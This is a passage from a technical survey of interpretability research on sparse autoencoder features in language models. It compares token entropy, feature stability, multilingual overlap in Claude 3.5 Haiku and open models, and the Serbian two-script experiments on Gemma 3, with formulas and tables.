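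The combination also has weaknesses. A feature at layer 0 of the trained model fires on "Kre" in surnames such as Kreikas and Kreiger, but its label, which describes words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or renewal, still scores 0.961. The score also depends on how the test is set up. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) compared four types of score on two models and found that pipeline choices were the main source of variation in scores.

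Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens a feature fires on. A feature that fires equally on "huge", "vast", "enormous" and "immense" has an entropy of 1.39 nats. So does one that fires equally on "taxes", "wi", "rac" and a comma, or one that fires equally on GPT-2's four tokens for the word "the". Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the tokens or measuring how similar they are in meaning.

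Names that span several tokens raise entropy too. One feature at layer 28 of the trained model fires on different pieces of Procter & Gamble's name, and its top passages are all about the company. Its entropy is 0.423, far above the 0.096 of a layer-4 feature for the word "black", although a single company is a narrower subject than a color.

Like a token count, entropy ignores context. One layer-8 feature, which fires on "you" in text that gives the reader advice or instructions, has an entropy of 0.057. A feature that fired on every "you" in the corpus would get about the same value. Heap and colleagues write that token entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness and call their analysis of it preliminary. Their result supports the narrower claim that features in deeper layers fire on a wider variety of tokens in trained Pythia models, but not in randomly initialised ones.

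### Stable and unstable features in GPT-2

A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), shows how features with similar entropy can differ in content. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so the dictionaries differ only because of their random starting weights.

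A feature in one dictionary is stable if at least 95% of the other 95 dictionaries contain a match, meaning a feature whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. It is unstable if at most 5% of them do. About half of the features were stable and just under a tenth were unstable.

Stable features form two clusters by token entropy, one low and one high, and so do unstable features. The stable features range from single words and tight groups of synonyms to concepts that many words can express. The unstable ones range from punctuation and formatting to fragments of words. For example, one unstable feature responds to words that start with "Div" or contain "div". Such a feature can fire on many vocabulary entries without representing anything about their meaning.

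The labels show the same difference. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B label each feature, and kept the labels that predicted the feature's firing with more than 70% accuracy. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. After seeing 100 sorted examples, GPT-5 assigned new labels to the right group 88% of the time from their text alone. Two dictionaries could therefore have the same average entropy even if one has mostly spelling features and the other mostly concept features.

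Unstable features also affect the model's output less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and this still harmed the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones. A plain average of token entropy over a dictionary gives unstable features the same weight as any other.

In the same study, the share of stable features collapsed in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, while their labels could still score highly. Reproducibility, like token entropy, therefore separates trained from random models where label scores may not. Reproducibility also tended to rise with depth in the trained GPT-2, where the unstable share fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. If spelling features are more often unstable, this fits with the rise in entropy that Heap and colleagues found. But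 reproducibility doesn't always rise with depth. In the clinical model that Sainsbury and colleagues studied, fewer features reappeared at layer 6 than at layer 0, and in one Pythia model with 65,536 features per dictionary, the unstable share was 4.9% at layer 4 and 46.8% at layer 7.

### Why values from the two studies cannot be compared

Gerasimov and colleagues compute token entropy from every position where a feature fires, counting each position once regardless of activation strength. Heap and colleagues use only the top activations and weight them by strength. The two methods would give very different results for a hypothetical feature that fires 100 times on "alone" with strength 10 and once on each of 900 other tokens with strength 0.1.

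| Which firings count | Weighting | Entropy in nats | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest | by strength | 0 | 1 |
| All 1,000 | by strength | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| All 1,000 | each counts once | 6.45 | about 630 |

Every row describes the same feature. Restricting the measure to top activations leaves out weak ones, while counting every activation equally lets weak and possibly accidental ones dominate. Neither choice is wrong, but the two studies' values are on different scales and shouldn't appear side by side.

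A feature that has fired $n$ times has fired on at most $n$ different tokens, so its entropy by count cannot exceed $\ln n$. With 20 firings the maximum is 3.00 nats, even if the feature would fire on thousands of different tokens in a larger sample.

Below the ceiling, entropy estimates from a small sample are still too low on average, because the sample misses some of the tokens. A feature that fires equally often on 100 tokens has a true entropy of 4.61 nats, but estimates from 20 firings average 2.87. For a feature that fires equally often on 1,000 tokens, the true value is 6.91 and the estimates average 2.98, so a difference of 2.30 nats shrinks to 0.11. Small samples can still separate a single-token feature from a broad one, but they are almost useless for comparing broad features with each other. The problem is worst for features that rarely fire. In the GPT-2 study, unstable features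 were active on 0.18% of positions and stable ones on 0.44%, so a given corpus yields fewer than half as many firings for the unstable features.

Entropy is often divided by its maximum. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does this for the entropy of a feature's activation across a model's layers, dividing by the logarithm of the number of layers so that shallow and deep models share a scale from 0 to 1. It is less clear what to divide token entropy by. An entropy of 1.39 nats is 46% of the maximum for 20 firings, but 13% of the maximum for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Dividing also doesn't remove the bias. Sampling the same number of firings for every feature, as for single-token counts, at least gives them all the same maximum.

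### Entropy over output tokens

Entropy can also describe the tokens a feature makes more likely, and then a low value can count in the feature's favour. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate this from the weights of the SAE and the model, without running any text. They take the feature's decoder direction, apply the model's final normalisation, and multiply by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. This gives a score $s_t$ for every vocabulary entry. They keep the 100 highest scores and compute

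$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{u \in \text{top }100} e^{s_u}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{t \in \text{top }100} p_t \ln p_t .$$

The maximum is $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats. A low value means that the feature pushes the model towards a few particular tokens.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if this entropy is low and its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in both spelling and the vectors that the model assigns to them. The cut-off for each of these three tests is the median at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, an average of 25.6% of the features in a layer pass all three. One promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes words for "your" in several languages.

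These features affect the output as predicted. Liu and Deng removed one feature at a time from the computation and measured the change in the score of the token it promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, in the layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that they tested. It was at most 0.13 for comparison features that had directions of similar length but failed all three tests.

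But a feature can count as "semantic" in this sense without being abstract. Another feature that passes promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", which share letters but not a meaning. The spelling test even favours such features over ones that promote synonyms like "huge" and "vast", which have no letters in common. A feature for a broad idea that makes hundreds of different words slightly more likely could fail because its output entropy would be high.

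A feature can have low input entropy and high output entropy, or the reverse. The one-layer model's feature for "the" in writing about machine learning fires mostly on one token but raises the scores of many next words. A feature that fires on many different tokens whenever the next word is likely to be "of" has high input entropy and low output entropy, but it is tied to a single word as closely as a feature that detects "of".

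Liu and Deng found that in Llama 3.1, the share of features that promote a coherent set of output tokens climbs from almost nothing in the early layers to more than half in the last one. The share aligned with a set of input tokens, measured by comparing the encoder with the model's input token vectors, is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Pythia, like Llama 3.1 and unlike Gemma 2, has separate input and output token vectors, so its features may follow the same course. If they do, the rise in token entropy that Heap and colleagues found is partly due to late features that represent the word the model is about to predict, instead of the word it has just read, rather than a more abstract idea.

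## Features shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models

Token entropy doesn't show whether the tokens a feature fires on have anything in common. Translations help because they change nearly all of a text's tokens but keep most of its meaning. If a feature fires on an English paragraph and its Chinese translation, but not on other Chinese paragraphs, it probably responds to something in the content. Templeton and colleagues showed this for single features of Claude 3 Sonnet, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A year later, researchers at Anthropic measured it for whole layers of a newer model.

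### Overlap between translated paragraphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features as their dictionary. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer, called the feature's layer, and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

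They collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph, they recorded which features fired anywhere in the text. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active in two versions at one layer, the feature-set overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

Suppose an English paragraph activates 300 features at some layer, its French translation activates 280, and 160 of these are the same. Together they activate 420 distinct features, so the overlap is 160/420, or 0.38. The baseline is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 280 features but shares only 60 with the English one, the overlap is 60/520, or 0.12.

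In Haiku, features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. This fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words and ideas, and late layers turn ideas back into tokens of a particular language. The pattern differs from that in Pythia, where token entropy rises steadily across layers. The two measures can differ because a late feature that helps the model choose among French words can fire on a wide variety of tokens and still be confined to French.

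Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. The size of this difference depends on how the proportion is defined. For example, if overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either text, two texts that each activate 100 features have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11, when they share 20 features and 40/160, or 0.25, when they share 40. Doubling the number of shared features therefore more than doubles the overlap. The two models also had separate dictionaries, which could account for part of the difference.

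Features that fire in several languages could still be irrelevant to what the model does, so Lindsey and colleagues also examined a single task, in which Haiku completes the sentence *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in their diagrams of all three computations. When they suppressed the "antonym" features and switched on "synonym" features found with an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This worked only once the synonym features were about four times as strong as normal, and the threshold was similar in all three languages.

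The shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on language-specific features. A feature can therefore respond equally in all three languages but affect the output more strongly in one of them.

### Why overlap grew with text length

In the September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee returned to these results and noticed that overlap increased with the length of the texts. This could be a problem for the measure, because a feature counts as active even if it fires only once, and longer texts give it more chances to fire. If every feature fired at random on 0.1% of tokens, the expected overlap between two unrelated texts would be about 1% at 20 tokens and about 10% at 200 tokens, even though no feature responded to meaning.

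Jermyn and Gurnee considered two explanations. One was that the score mostly reflected activations unrelated to meaning, such as weak accidental ones or those of features that represent position in a text. The other was that the model understands a text better after reading more of it, and so represents the two versions more similarly.

To test this, they compared only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then only the last sentences. First and last sentences are about equally long, so under the first explanation the two overlaps should be similar. In most pairs, the last sentences overlapped more. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Both results fit the second explanation, since a model with more information about two different topics should represent them more differently.

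The test compares about the same amount of text each time, so the gain in the last sentences is unlikely to come from longer samples collecting more stray activations. The unrelated pairs are also evidence against explaining the gain by features that fire late in any text, since these would have increased the overlap of unrelated last sentences too. But stray activations could still have contributed to the original increase with length, when the researchers compared whole paragraphs, so the test does not show how much of that increase came from richer understanding.

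Repetition within a text could also produce this pattern. Later sentences often repeat names and numbers from earlier ones, and English and French usually write these the same way. Features for a repeated name would increase overlap between translations and reduce it between unrelated texts. Running the same test on English and Chinese would help separate this effect from a deeper understanding of the topic. Jermyn and Gurnee present the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

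### A score for one feature

Overlap describes two texts, or a layer when averaged over many texts. To score a single feature, researchers measure how often it fires in each language and how evenly these rates are spread. Let $r_l$ be the share of tokens in language $l$ on which the feature fires, and let $L$ be the number of languages. The score is the entropy of the rates, divided by its maximum:

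$$p_l = \frac{r_l}{\sum_{k} r_k}, \qquad S = \frac{-\sum_{l} p_l \ln p_l}{\ln L} .$$

A score of 0 means that the feature fires in only one language, and a score of 1 means that it fires equally often in all of them. With three languages, the values look like this:

| Rate in English | Rate in French | Rate in Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.21 |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 0.63 |
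| 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.95 |

The score must use firing rates, because raw counts depend on how much text there is in each language. If 90% of a corpus is English and the rest is half French and half Chinese, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens in every language scores 0.36 using counts and 1 using rates. The score also depends on which languages the study includes. A feature that fires equally in English and French but not in Chinese scores 0.63, but it would score 1 if the study had left out Chinese. A feature shared by French, Spanish and Italian gets the same score as one shared by French, Korean and Arabic, although the languages in the second group differ much more from each other.

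This score has the advantage of requiring only text in each language, not translations. This is also its main weakness, because a feature can fire equally often in two languages on unrelated content. For example, the token "die" is a verb in English and an article in German. A feature that detects this token would fire in both languages but represent only a shared spelling.

### Where shared features are in open models

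For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own language models so that they could control how much of each language was in the training text. Four of these models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. Another model of the same design was trained without English. They then trained cross-layer transcoders on the models, using text balanced across languages, and scored each feature on 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens. They counted the number of sequences in which a feature fires, rather than the number of tokens.

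The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't depend on English, or on having one dominant language. In a four-layer model, all layers scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only in models above a minimum size, but the four-layer models were also trained on much simpler text, translated children's stories.

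The averages give more weight to features that fire often. A feature active on half of all tokens counts 500 times as much as one active on 0.1%. In the last layers, a few features fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. These could account for much of the late fall even if most other features there are shared.

The early layers have a different problem. In layer 0, most features fire most strongly on a single token, but many also fire on unrelated tokens. Harrasse and colleagues think this is because the dictionary is too small for the vocabulary of five languages. The extra tokens make such features look multilingual, so the main results use only the 100 sequences on which each feature fires most strongly.

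Another of their results is hard to interpret. They report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English. But their definition requires at least half of the sequences that activate a language-specific feature to be in that language, so a feature could be specific to two languages only if those sequences were split evenly between them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) counted how many of 15 languages shared a feature, using public SAEs for the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model. A feature belonged to every language in which its firing rate was at least half of its highest rate. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while those specific to one language or shared by two to eight were mostly in the middle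 to late layers.

The two studies counted different features, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the peak in the middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues considered only features that, in at least one language, fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. They found 540 features specific to one language and 503 shared ones, together about 0.05% of the 2.1 million in the dictionaries. A feature that fires in nearly every example is unlikely to represent a particular idea, so their results are little help in locating features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

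The amount of sharing also varies greatly between models. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small models solve the same school mathematics problems in six languages, and kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. They trained TopK SAEs with 128 active features on the solutions, then measured what share of the 128 features was active in both of two languages at the same distance from the end of a solution.

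| Model | Problems kept | Layers examined | Active features shared by two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 137 | 15–30 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 151 and 202 | 16–26 and 21–34 | 11–15%, rising with depth to 50–62% |
| Phi-3 mini | 63 | 1–20 | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 11–27 | 4–6% |

Two random sets of 128 features from a dictionary of 12,288 would share about 1%, so the lowest value for Phi is close to chance. Values are low partly because the comparison uses single positions. Twenty tokens before the end, the German solution may be in the middle of a verb while the English one has reached a number. The Haiku comparison counted features that fired anywhere in a paragraph, which makes overlap much more likely. Using single positions can't explain why Gemma shares about twenty times as much as Llama, though. Bogdanov and Huang think architecture matters more than size,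 but the Llama SAEs were also trained on less than half as much data as the Gemma ones.

They also tested whether shared features do the same job in both languages by copying the features' activation values from one language's solution into another's and measuring how much the model's next-token prediction changed. They trained a second set of SAEs to produce similar features for the same problem in every language, which increased the overlap between languages at nearly every layer. In Gemma, however, swaps with these SAEs disrupted the prediction more per shared feature than swaps with the first set did, at all 16 layers. Higher overlap is therefore not enough to show that features are interchangeable.

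### Grammatical features

Grammar is a useful test case because languages mark the same category in very different ways. English often marks plurals with "-s", while Turkish uses "-ler" or "-lar". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent such categories in 23 languages. They used the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3, trained mainly on English, and Aya 23, built for these 23 languages.

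For each language and grammatical category, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the category from the model's activations. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced the classifier's output and kept the 32 most influential. For some categories, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

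Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and ran the classifiers again. When they removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, Llama 3's average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for nearly all of the effect. Accuracy fell across all the languages, which is stronger evidence of a shared representation than finding that the features fire often in each language.

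Some of this sharing may come from the SAEs, which Brinkmann and colleagues trained on the mostly English text of the Pile. Concepts that are rare in the training text seldom get their own feature, so these SAEs probably have few features specific to Turkish or Hebrew. When the model processes Turkish, the SAE has to reconstruct its activations from features learned mainly from English. The SAE for Llama 3 worked less well on some other languages. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 93% of the model's predictive performance on English, by the usual measure, and 81% on Chinese.

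The features also affect what the model writes. During translation, changing a single feature often turned a masculine pronoun into a feminine one or the present tense into the past, and rarely changed other grammatical categories. But some features that strongly influenced a classifier had little effect on the generated text.

### Wide spread without abstraction, and the reverse

Some features get a high score for spread without being abstract in the usual sense. Features for commas, the numeral 7, a surname such as Macron, and the first position in a text all fire in nearly every language.

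A baseline of unrelated paragraphs corrects for some of these cases. Commas and first positions occur in all paragraphs, so they increase the baseline as much as they increase the overlap between translations. Names and numbers appear in both versions of a paragraph but usually not in unrelated paragraphs, so they increase only the overlap between translations, just as a shared idea would. Chinese writers use Chinese characters for most foreign names, so the improvement for English–Chinese in Haiku is more convincing than one for English–French would be, although numerals can still be the same.

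Low spread across languages is equally ambiguous. A feature that detects French text fires on thousands of different tokens and depends on context, but its score is 0. Script can also lower the score. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that language-associated features mostly change when the same sentences are written in Latin letters. A feature for grammatical gender also can't spread to Turkish, which has no grammatical gender.

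Slang doesn't depend on particular words, but it still has mostly separate features in each language. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compares the 100 features most associated with slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. At one layer, 209 features are in only one of the three lists, 32 are in two, and 9 are in all three. Nine is far more than the 0.74 expected by chance, so some features respond to slang in general. The other features may be less language-specific than the lists suggest, since a feature ranked 100th in English and 101st in Russian counts as English only.

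Labels can make a language-specific feature seem more conceptual than it is. Andrylie and colleagues describe Korean features for King Sejong, who introduced the Korean alphabet in the fifteenth century, and for the alphabet itself. These labels describe only the strongest activations. To pass the filter, a feature must fire in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and hardly any ordinary text is about King Sejong, so these features are not good examples of narrow spread combined with an abstract subject. Another feature fires strongly on parts of Bulgarian words but counts as specific to Japanese, because the score is based on how often a feature fires, not how strongly.

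### Drawings, code and prose

Text can also express the same content as a word or as a drawing. In the October 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar describe a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fires on the word for "eye" in several languages and on the eyes of a smiley face. The feature fires when the face is ASCII art, which is made of keyboard characters, and each eye is an @. It also fires when the face is written in SVG, a code format that describes an image as a list of shapes, and each eye is a line of code for a small circle. The researchers removed all comments from the drawings, so no word in the text revealed what the shapes were.

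These versions share almost no surface form. Shared names and spelling can explain overlap between English and French, but not why one feature fires on "eye", on @ and on a circle. The researchers found similar features for mouths, ears, noses, dogs and cats in SAEs for the middle layers of models from Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They present these as examples and don't estimate how common such features are.

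The eye feature also depends on context. An @ alone does not activate it, but an @ below a few lines of ASCII art does. In SVG, the feature stopped firing when the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face, although the order makes little difference to where the shapes appear. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose feature fired until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. The model reads code from top to bottom, so at each shape it can use only the shapes it has already read. In another dog, drawn by a language model, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the red collar after the researchers moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes.

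Some of these features also change what the model draws. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one while pushing down a feature that usually fires just before the word "smile". The new face was frowning, and pushing the feature down also turned the smile in the ASCII drawing into a frown. At about half that strength, the mouth was a straight line.

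## Same meaning, different wording and script: the Serbian experiments on Gemma 3

In Serbian, an experimenter can change a text's script without changing its language, wording or meaning, whereas translating from English into Chinese changes the script, language and wording together. Serbian speakers use both a Cyrillic and a Latin alphabet, and a fixed rule converts each Cyrillic letter into one or two Latin ones, so "Београд" (Belgrade) becomes "Beograd". After the conversion, a language model receives almost entirely different tokens.

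Few other languages offer this. Hindi and Urdu are similar languages with different scripts, but their vocabularies also differ, and no exact rule converts one into the other. Researchers can write Hindi or Chinese in Latin letters, but such text is rare in training data, whereas both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use.

### A pilot with 30 sentences

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, wrote 30 triplets, each with a sentence of 7 to 13 words, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each text had English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic versions. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using public SAEs of 65,536 features at three or four layers per model. Karne measured feature-set overlap, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, but counted only features active at the last token of each text.

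Averaged over all models and layers, feature overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script, 0.54 for a Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the same script, and 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. Karne concludes that the features are more sensitive to word choice than to script. This does not hold for the smallest model, where overlap was 0.50 after changing the script and 0.60 (Latin) or 0.63 (Cyrillic) after paraphrasing. The two changes had about the same effect in the 1-billion-parameter model, and changing the script preserved clearly more features than paraphrasing only in models with at least 4 billion parameters.

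High overlap between scripts could come from memorization if the model was trained on the same articles in both alphabets. Karne therefore compared a sentence in one script with its paraphrase in the other, a pair unlikely to be in the training data. The overlap was 0.47, still well above the baseline.

### Correcting overlap for chance

The baseline makes it hard to compare models by raw overlap, because it was much lower in the larger ones. Let $J$ be the overlap of two related texts and $J_0$ the overlap of unrelated ones. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the features active in either text are shared because of what the texts have in common, and that the rest overlap only as much as in unrelated texts. Then

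$$J = c + (1 - c)\,J_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{J - J_0}{1 - J_0}.$$

The corrected score $c$ is 0 if related texts overlap no more than unrelated ones, and 1 if they activate identical sets. Applied to the pilot's figures, with $J_0$ as the average for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts, it gives:

| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, two scripts | Unrelated sentences, two scripts | Corrected: same sentence | Corrected: paraphrase in the other script |
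|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Raw overlap rises by less than a third from the smallest model to the largest, while the corrected score almost quadruples. If the baseline had stayed at 0.42, the largest model's corrected score would be 0.40 instead of 0.56.

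After correction (last column), the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase in the other script rises with model size, from 0.13 to 0.33. The raw overlap stays between 0.46 and 0.49. Karne suggests that it stays flat because larger models get better at recognising the same content but also become more sensitive to exact words, and the two effects cancel out. The corrected scores aren't flat, so this explanation is unnecessary for them.

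However, larger models are not necessarily more abstract in every language. For English sentences and their English paraphrases, the corrected score falls from 0.43 in the smallest model to 0.35 in the largest. For Serbian in Latin script, it rises from 0.20 to 0.36, but this may be because the larger models have learned Serbian better. If the smallest model knows little Serbian, many of its active features would represent little more than "Serbian text". That would explain why two unrelated Serbian Latin sentences overlap by 0.49 in this model, compared with 0.35 for two unrelated English ones.

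The correction also assumes that features not shared through meaning overlap at the same rate as in unrelated texts. It can't remove differences between the SAEs, since each model has its own. The sample is also small, at 30 sentences.

### Three hundred sentences, four versions

The larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, also by Karne, covers all 62 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It uses 300 sentences of news, travel advice and educational text from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Russian is also written in Cyrillic, so comparing it with Serbian Cyrillic changes the language but keeps the script.

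Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Serbian and Russian. Two native speakers per language checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the others, usually by changing one to three words. Each text is also paired with an unrelated text of similar length.

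The SAEs had 16,384 features and a low L0, between 10 and 20. The last column of the table converts each overlap into a number of shared features, assuming each text has 22 active features, which is about the average Karne measured at layer 31.

| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
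| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | about 15 |
| All three | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| All three, and the meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 5 |

Correcting for chance lowers the 0.39 to 0.30, which is still a substantial amount of sharing between texts in different languages and alphabets. Claude had instructions to keep names, numbers and technical terms in the paraphrases, which can raise the 0.63 for wording.

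The four overlaps also vary with depth in different ways. Overlap between scripts stays high through most of the model and drops sharply near the output. Overlap between Serbian and Russian is high in the early layers and declines through the second half. Overlap between paraphrases is roughly flat. When script, language and wording all change, overlap drops in the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower middle of the model, and then declines. This peak resembles the results for Haiku. The flat result for paraphrases is more surprising, because if middle layers represented ideas and outer layers represented words, paraphrases should also overlap most in the middle.

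Karne repeated the comparison with other SAEs and models. Dictionaries with 262,144 features gave nearly the same curves, shifted down. SAEs with a higher L0 also preserved the order of the four comparisons and their changes with depth. The downward shift affects comparisons between studies, such as with the pilot, where English paraphrases had an overlap of 0.48 in the same 27-billion-parameter model. The pilot used different sentences, fewer layers, larger dictionaries and a higher L0, so the difference from 0.63 is weak evidence about the model.

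Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters gave similar results, as did Llama 3.1 8B, though its values were lower. Llama's mean overlap between scripts was 0.48, within the 0.4 to 0.6 range for its paraphrases, so the finding that script matters less than wording is less clear outside Gemma.

The Cyrillic sentences averaged 45 tokens and their Latin versions 39.5, so differences in length might have affected the overlap. The difference in token count correlated with overlap at −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences.

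### Paraphrase invariance of a single feature

Overlap describes a pair of texts. To score one feature, let $r_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ fires on a rewording of a text, given that it fires on the original. Let $u_i$ be the probability that it fires on an unrelated text. Paraphrase invariance is the difference,

$$I_i = r_i - u_i .$$

A feature that fires on every text shows why the subtraction is necessary. It still fires after every rewording, so $r_i = 1$, but it carries no information about meaning. Since $u_i$ is also 1, the feature's invariance is 0.

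The problem also appears in real dictionaries. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured $r_i$, which they call sensitivity, for TopK SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2. In a dictionary of 3,072 features, those active on at least half of all inputs had an average sensitivity of 0.998, compared with 0.650 for those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. If features fire on unrelated texts about as often as on inputs in general, subtracting that rate reverses the order, giving the common features an average invariance of at most 0.50 and the rare ones at least 0.60.

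Dividing by $1 - u_i$, as in the correction for overlap, would reverse it again. A feature with $r_i = 0.998$ and $u_i = 0.5$ would score 0.996. The plain difference also has a drawback, because a feature that perfectly tracks a property that half of all texts have, such as past tense, can't score above 0.5. Reporting both rates next to the difference is best.

A feature that only detects a word can still have high sensitivity. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. One of their examples is a feature for watermelons, and the new passages for it contain the word "watermelon". A single-token feature can score perfectly on this test, so a test of abstractness needs rewordings that avoid the original words.

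Failures in this test are more informative. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Passage quality does not explain these failures. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. A feature can therefore have an accurate description and still fail to fire on many texts that fit it.

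A feature in a TopK SAE can also miss a rewording because other features overtake it, even if its own score barely changes. Huang and colleagues found that the features closest to the cut-off failed to fire on a paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. When they raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Dictionary size made little difference between 3,072 and 12,288 features. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries, but theirs had up to a million features. They also had to exclude 51% of the features in their 65,000-feature Gemma dictionaries and 79% in the largest, so they compared different shares of each dictionary.

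### How often content features miss

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests individual features at four layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A feature qualifies for a given sentence if it fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if its label describes content rather than spelling, script or language. Claude Sonnet wrote the labels used in the main results. A miss means that a qualifying feature does not fire on another version of that sentence.

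| Layer | English rewording | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

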